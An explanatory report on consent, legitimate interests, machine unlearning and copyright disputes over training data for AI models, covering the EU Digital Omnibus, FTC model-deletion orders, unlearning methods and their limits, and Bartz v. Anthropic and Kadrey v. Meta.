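AI developers already rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for training on personal data, though KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes this basis as legally disputed. The EDPB accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interests can support AI training in some cases. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court accepted legitimate interests as the basis, but in summary proceedings, which do not finally settle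 the question.

The European Commission proposed a clearer rule in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, rejected the proposed article in their draft of April 2026, according to Agence Europe (2026). The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor had favoured such a provision if it came with safeguards. The idea returned in a draft of 21 May, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*. In September, industry groups complained in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that it appeared only in a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding by itself, and asked for an article instead.

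The position that EU governments announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) includes a new Article 88bis, which would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that people would keep the right to object, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. It is not yet law, and White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions must wait for the European Parliament to agree on its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027.

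In *AI* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb attacks the article, arguing that companies would automatically be assumed to have an overriding interest and could use everything they have gathered over decades, including data on people who were never their customers. This may overstate the change. The article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains the balancing test, so a court might still require that test. But noyb has a good point about the safeguards. The Council added references to the right to object and to companies' organisational duties, but both already apply.

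Article 88bis would confirm that companies may train on people's old posts without their consent. People would still have shared those posts without consenting to training, but the lack of consent would matter less.

### Consent given under an older law

A new law can also change what counts as consent, and legislators must then decide what happens to permissions people gave earlier. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, companies could keep relying on older consents that met its conditions but had to renew the rest. The EDPB says that consents without any surviving record automatically fell below the new standard, even if the person had agreed, because a company must now be able to prove consent.

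A company unable to renew its consents could, as a one-off, move to a different lawful basis if the continued processing was fair and the company could account for it. Otherwise it had to stop the processing.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is more lenient than the GDPR about consent obtained before it took effect. Under section 5(2), a company with such consent must send the person a notice describing the data and the purpose as soon as is reasonably practicable, and it may continue to process the data unless the person withdraws consent. Indian law therefore lets later information support an earlier consent, whereas the GDPR requires that people have the essential information before they agree. A company that never obtained consent cannot use the notice to make up for it.

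### Changes to terms of service

Companies often try to get permission for a new use of personal data by rewriting their terms. The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its best-known case on rewritten privacy terms concerned Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading kits.

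Gateway's privacy policy promised not to rent out customers' information without their explicit consent. In 2003 the company began renting it to marketers anyway, including the age ranges and gender of customers' children, and then rewrote the policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that the renting had broken the company's promise, and that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was an unfair practice in itself. Gateway settled in 2004, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory. The company agreed to obtain customers' express consent before applying such policy changes to data it had already collected, and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

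FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI in February 2024. They warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly and retroactively changed its terms so that it could train AI on its customers' data. This was the staff's view, not a new rule. Both the case and the warning concern data that a company collected under one promise and then used under another.

Anthropic took a different approach when it changed its terms for Claude, its AI model, in August 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business, government or education services. Existing users had until 8 October to decide whether to allow training on their chats, and after that they had to choose to keep using Claude. If they allowed training, the company would keep their data for five years instead of 30 days.

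The new terms apply only to new or resumed chats. A conversation from 2024 stays outside them unless the user reopens and continues it. In Robol and colleagues' vocabulary, permission is non-retroactive for dormant chats and can be retroactive for resumed ones. A user who returns to an old chat to ask one more question may not realise that this brings the chat under the new terms.

Users can change the setting later. *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* (2025), a summary of the new terms by the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), explains that a change affects only future chats and that users cannot withdraw data already used. Anthropic separately promises not to use deleted conversations for future training.

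Anthropic previously trained on chats only if users had switched a setting on. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change to a system in which users have to switch it off. According to ICAI, the notice to existing users had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch already set to "On". A company that needed consent under the GDPR would have trouble with that design, since the EDPB does not accept pre-ticked boxes. A company that relied on legitimate interests instead would not need consent, but it would have to pass the balancing test and respect objections.

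Meta sought broader permission in autumn 2026 through new terms for business accounts, which would have let it "use any content from such domains, web pages, or URLs" that businesses had connected to their accounts to develop and train its products. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes the anger of artists and small business owners. Meta postponed the start from 30 October to 20 November, removed the word "train" and limited the uses to advertising and business products.

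Removing the word "train" did not clearly rule out training, because the revised terms still gave Meta wide scope to develop its products. In early November Meta paused the changes, leaving the existing terms in force. Cole (2026) reports in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* that by then a Norwegian court had temporarily suspended the new terms in a case supported by 180 media companies, and the UK's competition authority had announced an investigation.

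Even if Meta had kept the terms, a business could not have consented on behalf of everyone on its website. A wedding photographer who accepts new terms may own the copyright in the pictures, but the guests have their own rights over their personal data. Under the GDPR, Meta would have needed the guests' consent or another lawful basis. In Britain and the EU, individuals could object to Meta's use of their information for AI. Some Instagram users explained how and reported that Meta had approved their objections. Cole tried the objection form from a US account, using connections that appeared to come from London and Belgium, and got an error.

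### Broad consent to unknown future uses

Medical researchers had to deal with unknown future uses long before AI developers did. A biobank may store blood samples for decades, and nobody can list in advance every study that will use them. Many biobanks therefore ask for broad consent, which covers a range of future research under stated conditions.

Mats Hansson and colleagues defended broad consent in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2006. They considered it valid if the biobank handles personal information safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics board approves each new study. They also appealed to autonomy, since a donor may want to support research that nobody has planned yet, and a rule against broad consent takes that choice away.

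The GDPR partly allows for this view. Under Recital 33, people should be able to consent to "certain areas of scientific research" when researchers cannot fully identify the purpose at the start. The EDPB reads this narrowly. Researchers must still describe the purpose as well as they can, and should ask for consent again before later stages of a project where possible. They can also give donors a detailed research plan and regular updates. Donors keep the right to withdraw even if this damages the study.

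The EDPB also limits "scientific research" to projects that follow the ethical and methodological standards of their field. A company training a general-purpose chatbot might meet those standards for some of its work, but it could not simply call the whole product research.

In *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), Giada Pistilli and Bruna Trevelin, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, doubt that consent can work in AI as it usually does. They describe a "scope problem". A voice actor may agree to provide recordings for a system that narrates audiobooks, but the same model could later make a voice like the actor's endorse a politician or deliver hate speech. They argue that the actor's consent cannot be properly informed because nobody can foresee all the possible outputs. People whose photographs a company scrapes from the web are worse off, since nobody asks for their consent. A website owner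 can signal that scrapers should keep out, but the people in the pictures usually cannot.

Their second objection, the "temporality problem", is that the actor can give consent in a moment, but withdrawing it may require the developer to retrain the whole model. Developers also keep adjusting models after the first training, so the original agreement applies less and less to the current system. Companies that build on somebody else's model often lack the original dataset, so they could not ask the people in it for new consent.

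The scope problem is less serious if a developer limits the use. Consent under the GDPR must be specific about the purpose, and people can understand a purpose without foreseeing every result. A voice actor cannot predict every sentence of an audiobook but can understand what narrating audiobooks involves. If the developer offers the voice only for that purpose and prevents other uses, the consent can be specific enough. A request to train "future AI products" gives the actor much less to base a decision on, and usually no ethics board reviews those products later.

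Limiting the purpose does not solve the problem of withdrawal. A biobank can destroy a blood sample when its donor withdraws, even though the results of finished studies remain. An AI developer can delete an actor's recordings, but it still has a model that can imitate the actor's voice.

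## What can be undone after a model is trained

Deleting the voice actor's recordings leaves their influence in the model's weights, and the developer cannot simply subtract it. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and training moves it halfway towards each example in turn. With the examples 8, 4 and 6, the weight goes to 4, stays at 4 and ends at 5. Without the 8, it goes to 2 and ends at 4. The 8 moved the weight up by 4, but subtracting 4 from the final 5 gives 1 instead of the 4 that training without the 8 produces, because each later step depended on where the weight already was.

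The right correction is easy to work out for this toy model, but in a large neural network, the effect of each example depends on the current values of all the weights, which earlier examples helped to set. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain that there is no efficient way to measure how one example changed such a network. Training also involves chance, such as in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data usually end with different weights.

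### What counts as removal

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Bourtoule and colleagues define it strictly enough that a method unlearns Lena's photograph if the models it produces have exactly the same probability distribution as models trained without the photograph from the start.

Nobody can confirm by looking at a model's weights that it was trained without Lena's photograph. Two models may have had the same or different training data, whether or not their weights match. The evidence has to come from how the developer made the model, so this status itself depends on the model's origin.

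Full retraining is the most reliable option. The hosting site deletes Lena's photograph, trains a new model from random starting weights on the remaining data, and stops using the old model. This fails if another copy of the photograph is still in the dataset, or if the site trains the new model on the old model's outputs, which can pass on the photograph's influence.

Exact unlearning gives the same guarantee as retraining the model from scratch without the data, but repeats only part of the training. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the data. An output filter leaves the weights unchanged and blocks certain answers before users see them.

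| Method | What it removes | Evidence of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All influence of the deleted data | Records of the dataset and the new training run |
| Exact unlearning | All influence of the deleted data | The same records, plus proof of where each item was |
| Approximate unlearning | Some influence, by an uncertain amount | Tests of the model's behaviour |
| Output filtering | Nothing from the weights | Tests showing that the filter blocks the answers |

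### How SISA training works

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the best-known method of exact unlearning, SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It limits in advance how far each example's influence can spread:

1. The developer divides the dataset at random into equal parts called shards, with each item in only one shard.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each shard, in isolation, so that no information passes between the models.
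3. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices. Training starts on slice 1, continues on slices 1 and 2 together, and so on. The developer saves the weights before adding each new slice.
4. When someone uses the system, every model makes a prediction and the system aggregates them, for instance by majority vote.

To delete an item, the developer finds its shard and slice, restores the weights saved before that slice, and retrains from there without the item. The other shards' models were never trained on the item, so they stay as they are.

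Suppose the hosting site has 20 shards of four slices each, and Lena's photograph is in slice 3 of shard 7. If training on one slice takes one unit of work, the four steps for a shard take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, or 10 in total. The site has to repeat only the last two steps for shard 7, which take 7 of the 200 units needed for all 20 shards, or 3.5%. If the photograph were in slice 1, the site would have to retrain the whole shard, which is 5% of the total.

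The savings shrink as more people ask for deletion. With *S* equal shards, a random deletion misses any given shard with probability 1 − 1/*S*, and *k* independent deletions all miss it with probability (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore:

*S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*)

With 20 shards, ten deletions affect about 8 shards, 60 affect about 19, and 100 affect nearly all 20. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three deletion requests per shard on average.

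The formula assumes the site collects the requests and handles them together. If it handled 100 requests one at a time, it would retrain a shard 100 times. Without slicing, that is as much work as five complete training runs, though still far less than retraining the whole system after each request.

Using more shards reduces the share that deletions affect. With 200 shards, 100 deletions affect about 79, or 39% of them, but each model learns from only half a percent of the data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to stop models from memorizing data, adds that the developer has more models to train and maintain.

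Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It handled eight deletion requests on Purchase 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on SVHN 2.45 times as fast. Both datasets are simple, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on each.

ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was much harder. For 39 deletion requests, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and the share of images with the right category among the system's five best guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting each shard from a model already trained on other data cut that drop to about two points. But SISA cannot remove anything from the starting model, so the starting model must be trained only on data that nobody will ask to delete.

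### Preparing before training

A developer has to set up SISA before training begins. If the hosting site trained one model on all its photographs, it has no separate shard models to retrain and no saved weights from before it used Lena's photograph. The developer also has to record each item's shard and slice when dividing the data. Without that record, the site could delete the photograph but would not know which model to retrain.

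Developers can further reduce retraining by arranging the data according to which users are likely to ask for deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues consider a company operating in several countries, where some users are more likely than others to ask. Like obtaining consent, arranging the data has to happen before the company trains the model.

Few language model developers have prepared in this way. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), SISA-style methods are rarely practical for modern language models because they need specialized training systems and far more storage. Most research on unlearning in these models therefore concerns approximate methods.

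### Testing approximate unlearning

The simplest approximate method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know". Developers usually also train on data they want to keep, to limit the damage to the model's other abilities.

A model's wrong answer doesn't prove that the information is gone. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which rewording the questions raised some models' scores on supposedly removed facts tenfold. The paper therefore evaluates the tests used to check whether information has been removed.

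The experiment used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can control which models learn about them. Using a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, the team set the task of removing 400 examples, a tenth of the set. They trained 30 models with the target information and 30 without it, then checked whether they could tell the two groups apart using 12 measures of unlearning.

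ROUGE, a common measure, compares the wording of a model's answer with that of the correct answer. Dorna and colleagues compared pairs of models in which only one had the information. That model scored higher only 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A low ROUGE score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

They also gave unlearned models further training on the removed data. Many recovered the information faster than a model that had never had it, and ROUGE got a robustness score of only 0.48 out of 1 on this test. The speed matters because any model can learn the facts with enough training, so high accuracy after unlimited retraining doesn't suggest that the information was still there. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, recommends giving the same further training to a reference model built only from the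 retained data. If the unlearned model consistently recovers the information faster than the reference, that suggests some of it remained.

Another test avoids teaching the model the answers. Researchers remove two groups of facts from a model, retrain it on one group, and ask it about the other. If the retraining facts give no clues to the others, any of the others that the model recovers must have stayed in its weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes this design. It reports that Deeb and Roger used it in 2024 and recovered more than 88% of the removed information from models treated with leading methods.

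Even unrelated training can bring back information that developers tried to remove from a model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model that had undergone such removal for dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning, or further training, on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous capabilities. Ten unrelated examples could hardly have taught the model this knowledge, so the removal method must have mostly hidden it rather than erased it.

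Newer methods do somewhat better. In a test on TOFU, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models treated with its method, DareU, recovered the removed answers more slowly than those treated with gradient ascent and other standard methods. DareU still fell short of full retraining. Other researchers simulate later fine-tuning during unlearning, so that the removal is more likely to survive it. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes several such defences and proposes one that also aims to keep the model able to learn new tasks. A removal that survives the simulated fine-tuning may still be undone by other kinds that an outsider might try.

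### Removal undone by compression

Unlearned information can also return without further training. Developers often make models cheaper to run through quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. Four-bit quantization allows only 16 values. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48 and the available values include 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the weight rounds to 0.5 either way, so quantization cancels the change.

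*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that rounding weights to four bits can undo unlearning in the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Many unlearning methods change the weights only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities, and four-bit rounding often erases such small changes. Eight-bit rounding, which allows 256 values, undid much less of the unlearning. Unlearning by gradient ascent appeared to survive even four-bit rounding, but it did so by badly damaging the model.

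The effect varies with the data. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method on news articles and books. After four-bit quantization, the score for word-for-word memory of the removed news articles rose from 1.10 to 5.79 on a 100-point scale, and the score for knowledge of their contents rose from 19.37 to 28.80. For the books, the word-for-word score barely changed and the knowledge score fell from 30.90 to 25.48.

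The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) say that personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a trained model with current techniques. They add that unlearning could become an alternative to output filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion.

### Models built with unlawfully processed data

A trained model may contain personal data that its developer had no right to use. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) considers whether this makes later use of the model unlawful too. Its answer depends on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data.

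Suppose first that the hosting site trained a model on Lena's photographs without a lawful basis, and now runs that model, which retains her data. If a regulator orders the site to delete the data, the site can no longer process them in the model either. Without such an order, the regulator has to examine whether training and deployment had separate purposes, and how far the lack of a lawful basis for training affects deployment. If the site relies on legitimate interests to run the model, the unlawful training counts in the balancing test, for instance because Lena would not expect this use.

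Suppose the site supplies the model to a travel agency. The agency is responsible for its own processing, so the regulator will ask whether it made appropriate checks on the model's origin. The agency should consider, for example, whether the data came from a security breach and whether a regulator or court had already found an infringement. More serious risks call for more thorough checks. For some high-risk AI systems, EU law requires a declaration that the system complies with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat this as conclusive. Good faith alone does not protect the agency, although it would protect an honest buyer of a swindler's bicycle.

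The outcome is different if the site makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. If running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the EDPB concludes that the unlawful training should not affect that operation. If the travel agency's customers later type in their own details, the GDPR applies to those details, but the unlawful training should not make it unlawful to process them.

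If a model trained unlawfully on personal data is now anonymous, its later use can fall outside the GDPR, which covers only information about identifiable people. Anonymity depends on what the model contains now, regardless of how the data was obtained. The training was still unlawful, and a regulator can still impose a penalty for it or order other corrective measures.

The EDPB says in its summary of the opinion that a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it, or extract their data by querying it. Approximate unlearning may not meet this standard, since a model that reveals Lena's address again after a little fine-tuning would be hard to call anonymous.

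The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) add that whether data are anonymous may depend on who holds them. The same model might therefore be anonymous for a customer who can only send it questions but not for the site, which has the weights and the original photographs. These guidelines are also a draft, open for public comment until 30 October 2026 (Ravia and Hammer, *EDPB Adopts Landmark Guidelines on Anonymization and Web Scraping for Generative AI*, 2026).

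If personal data remain in the model, the opinion gives companies little certainty. The EDPB prefers case-by-case judgment because infringements differ in gravity, the number of people affected and the risks to them. National law can be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for example, prohibits the use of data processed in violation of the rules.

Regulators can fine the company, temporarily limit its processing, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. They may consider whether the company could retrain the model instead.

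### Orders to delete models

Before the EDPB published its opinion, the US FTC had already begun ordering companies to delete models. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had collected Facebook users' data, required the firm to delete algorithms derived "in whole or in part" from that data.

The remedy became widely known through an order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the company had to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, and the models it had developed from users' uploads. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the January 2021 settlement gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy this "Affected Work Product". The order became final in May 2021.

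In March 2022, the FTC obtained a similar order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app for children. *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (Hutson and Winters, 2022) describes this case as confirming that the remedy also applied to violations of children's privacy.

More orders followed in 2023. CyberScoop reports that a proposed settlement in May required an education technology company to delete models built with schoolchildren's data. Another, with Amazon's camera company Ring, required Ring to delete algorithms developed from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, according to an article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A separate settlement required Amazon to delete children's data and voice recordings.

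These cases do not show that a court would order the same thing over a company's objection. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel note that most FTC cases end in settlements, in which the agency can often get terms that a court might not impose. Wilf-Townsend wrote in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that no court had yet ruled on model deletion and no statute or regulation specifically provided for it.

The FTC may now be losing interest in the remedy. In March 2026 it settled with OkCupid, a dating site that had breached its own privacy policy in 2014 by giving users' photographs to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. Law360 reports that the settlement required neither payment nor deletion of data.

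Clarifai deleted three million photographs and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April, although nobody had accused it of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. It had received the photographs almost 12 years earlier.

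### When only a small share of the data is unlawful

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because a company must destroy a model if any fraction of its training data was unlawful. Suppose a company spends €50 million training a model on a billion photographs, 1,000 of which it obtained unlawfully. Those 1,000 are a millionth of the data, so their proportional share of the cost is €50, but the company must destroy the whole model. The rule applies even if the model would work just as well without those photographs and the company made an honest mistake.

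Supporters often call model deletion "algorithmic disgorgement", after a remedy that makes wrongdoers give up what they gained. Wilf-Townsend objects that ordinary disgorgement requires a causal link between the wrong and the gain, and limits the penalty to that gain. He also worries that in a private lawsuit, a claimant with a small loss could threaten a company's most valuable product and demand a large settlement.

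One reply is that a penalty limited to the value of the photographs would be too weak to deter companies, because a company that is seldom caught would save money by not asking. The same problem arises if companies can get permission late at the ordinary price. Deletion is much harder to treat as a cost of doing business. Gesser and colleagues note that complex models can take years and millions of dollars to develop and are hard to replace.

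This reply justifies a penalty well above the company's gain, but not necessarily the loss of the model. A large enough fine would also make it cheaper to ask first. Deletion is easier to justify when the harm comes from the model's continued use. A fine would not stop a facial-recognition model built mostly from unlawfully obtained faces from identifying people. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the FTC's past orders were plausibly proportionate and would keep deletion as a remedy, but wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, who would suffer from deletion, and whether a narrower remedy would work.

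A narrower remedy is easier to find if the developer prepared for one. A company that used SISA and kept records of its data could identify the shards containing the 1,000 photographs and offer to retrain only the models trained on them. The photographs would affect nearly all of 20 shards if they were scattered at random, but might affect only one if they came from a single supplier whose data the company had kept together. A company without such records might not even be able to prove that the unlawful share was small.

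## Licences and the lawful acquisition of training works

Copyright disputes over training data also depend on where the data came from. People often confuse three questions: whether the developer obtained its copy of a work lawfully, whether a licence covered the training, and whether the training needed a licence at all. The answers can differ. A developer that buys a novel in a shop has a lawful copy but no licence to reproduce it. If it takes the novel from a pirate site instead, it may still use it in a way that needs no permission.

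In the United States, copying a protected work without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies. The main exception is fair use, which courts decide by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. A use does better on the first factor if it is transformative, meaning it has a new purpose or character. In June 2025 two judges of the same California court applied these factors to training on pirated books and disagreed about how to treat the download.

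### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), written by Judge William Alsup, describes two ways the company had acquired books. Between early 2021 and July 2022, it downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections, including Library Genesis (LibGen). In 2024 it began buying printed books in bulk, often second-hand, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put both the pirated and the scanned files into a central library that it meant to keep forever, and engineers copied selections from it to train models.

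Anthropic argued that all this copying had a single use, which was training. Alsup found several uses and required a separate justification for each.

He held that training was a fair use. The models learned statistical relationships between pieces of text to write new text, and the authors did not claim that Claude had ever given users an infringing copy of their books. Scanning the purchased books was also fair, on the narrower ground that each digital file replaced a paper copy Anthropic owned and the company did not share the files with anyone else.

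Alsup did not excuse the pirated library. Each download replaced a copy Anthropic could have bought, and the company kept the books even after deciding never to train on them. Someone who copies a textbook from a pirate site, he wrote, "has infringed already, full stop". Anthropic argued that it could have obtained the books without paying their authors anyway, by borrowing them from a library or buying them second-hand. Alsup answered that it had downloaded them instead. His answer resembles Skala's point that one file derives from another only if somebody actually made it from the other.

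Anthropic later bought printed copies of every book in the lawsuit. Alsup wrote that a later purchase "will not absolve it of liability for the theft" but might affect the amount of statutory damages.

Alsup refused Anthropic's request for judgment on the pirated copies and sent that issue to trial. Because only Anthropic had asked for judgment, the order did not finally decide that it was liable.

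Anthropic also benefited from having training and the library copies treated as separate uses. The training counted as fair use even though some of the books were pirated. The unlawful downloading therefore affected the status of the library copies but not of the models. The FTC's deletion orders, by contrast, cover any model built with unlawfully obtained data.

### The Anthropic settlement

The parties settled for $1.5 billion before the trial. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, as the authors' lawyers announced in *Historic Anthropic Copyright Settlement Receives Final Approval* (Lieff Cabraser, 2026). She overruled all 53 objections, according to *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026).

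Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that rights holders filed claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works. There were far fewer eligible works than the seven million copies in the library, partly because many copies were duplicates and partly because only works with a registered copyright qualified. After legal fees and other costs, about $3,127 remains for each claimed work. Authors whose publishing contracts are still in force normally share this equally with their publishers. Three notices of appeal followed in August, two of them about lawyers' fees.

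The authors could have won much more or much less at trial. US law sets statutory damages at $750 or more per work in an ordinary case, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The total for 482,460 works would be between about $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic's later purchases could have affected the award within that range, but on Alsup's reasoning they could not have reduced it to zero.

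The settlement releases claims over Anthropic's past conduct and requires the company to destroy the pirated files, but it does not license future training. It also sets no precedent, so other courts can still reject Alsup's view of downloading.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Judge Vince Chhabria had already rejected that view in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), decided in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California two days after Alsup's order. Thirteen authors had sued Meta over the training of its Llama models. Meta first downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether the books would be useful for training, and planned to seek licences if they were. It discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. After failing to acquire them, it decided in spring 2023 to train on the pirated copies.

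The authors argued that a developer who starts from an unauthorized copy cannot claim fair use. Chhabria answered that calling the download piracy "begs the question", because the fair use test is meant to determine whether the copying was unlawful. He accepted that downloading a book and training on it are different uses, but held that the download "must still be considered in light of its ultimate, highly transformative purpose", and was therefore transformative because the training was. He cited Alsup's order as taking the contrary view.

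Chhabria treated the source of the books as relevant. It could count against a developer whose downloads helped pirate libraries survive, for example by bringing them advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence that Meta's downloads had done so. He thought bad faith should matter little, because a copier's motives do not affect whether its product competes with the original.

His ruling binds only the thirteen authors, and it depended on the weakness of their evidence. He thought the argument that AI-written books could crowd out human ones was far more promising, but the authors had barely supported it.

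The ruling also left open a claim that Meta had distributed books to others. Meta had used torrenting, in which many computers exchange small pieces of a file. By default, the software uploads pieces to other users while it is downloading. A Meta engineer blocked uploads after each download finished but apparently not during it. Uploading books to strangers does not train a model, so the training purpose may not excuse it.

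### Which event fixes the status

On Alsup's view, the download alone fixes the status of a pirated copy. On Chhabria's, the download does so together with its purpose.

Nothing in Chhabria's reasoning suggests that a later decision to train a model would give an earlier download a transformative purpose. He relied on evidence that Meta had downloaded the books for training or to explore training. That evidence would be missing if a company downloaded pirated novels in March for its staff to read and decided only in June to train a model on them.

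The two judges also had different facts before them, so the direct conflict between their rulings is narrower than the results suggest. Anthropic kept a general library that included books it had decided not to train on, while the evidence before Chhabria was that all of Meta's downloads were for training. Alsup doubted that a company could justify downloading a pirated book even if it trained on the book at once and then deleted it, but he did not need to decide the point.

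| Act | Alsup in *Bartz* | Chhabria in *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| Training on books | Fair use | Fair use, on these authors' evidence |
| Scanning purchased books | Fair use | Not at issue |
| Downloading pirated books only to train | Doubted, but not decided | Fair use |
| Keeping pirated books as a general library | Not fair use | Not at issue |
| Uploading books while torrenting | Not at issue | Left open |
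| Buying a pirated book later | Does not remove liability | Not at issue |

Both judges relied on an earlier case about Google Books, a search tool that Google built by scanning library books. Chhabria read it to mean that a court should judge the first copy by the purpose of the whole project. Alsup stressed that the libraries already had authorized copies for Google to scan.

Alsup's stronger argument is that if people could take a book because they intended to make fair use of it later, reviewers and researchers would never have to buy one. Anthropic conceded at the hearing that such a rule would destroy academic publishing. Chhabria has a good reply on harm, which is that copyright is meant to protect the market for a work, and an author earns nothing directly from a second-hand sale either. That reply is weaker when the developer would otherwise have bought the book new or licensed it.

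### Rulings and pending cases by December 2026

The conflict over downloading remained unresolved in late 2026. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that autumn against a legal research startup that had used content from Westlaw, a rival service. The judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, so the ruling did not settle whether developers may train chatbots on pirated books.

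Judge Sidney Stein in New York is hearing a larger dispute, which combines a dozen or so lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides asked him in September to rule without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI cites 20 supporting briefs, including one from the US government, against publishers who assert rights in 10.8 million works. Stein had not ruled by mid-November.

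Some of those briefs continue the argument between Alsup and Chhabria. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) argues that taking works from "unsavory sources" is not a distinct use, and that courts should consider it under the fourth factor, the effect on the market. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents creators, argues that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. If Stein accepts Sag's argument, the source of a book could still affect the result, but the authors would have to connect it to lost sales or licences.

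The publisher Entrepreneur Media's lawsuit against Meta over pirated books is due to go to trial on 3 May 2027. Judge Chhabria will hear motions on 25 February that could decide the case before trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). In another case, a California judge dismissed music publishers' claims that Anthropic had copied the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs, but let them amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

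### How licence labels go wrong

If training is not a fair use, the developer needs a licence from each rights holder, and one agreement may cover only part of a dataset. In *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) caution that deals between record companies and AI developers do not by themselves establish where all the training data came from or settle other people's claims.

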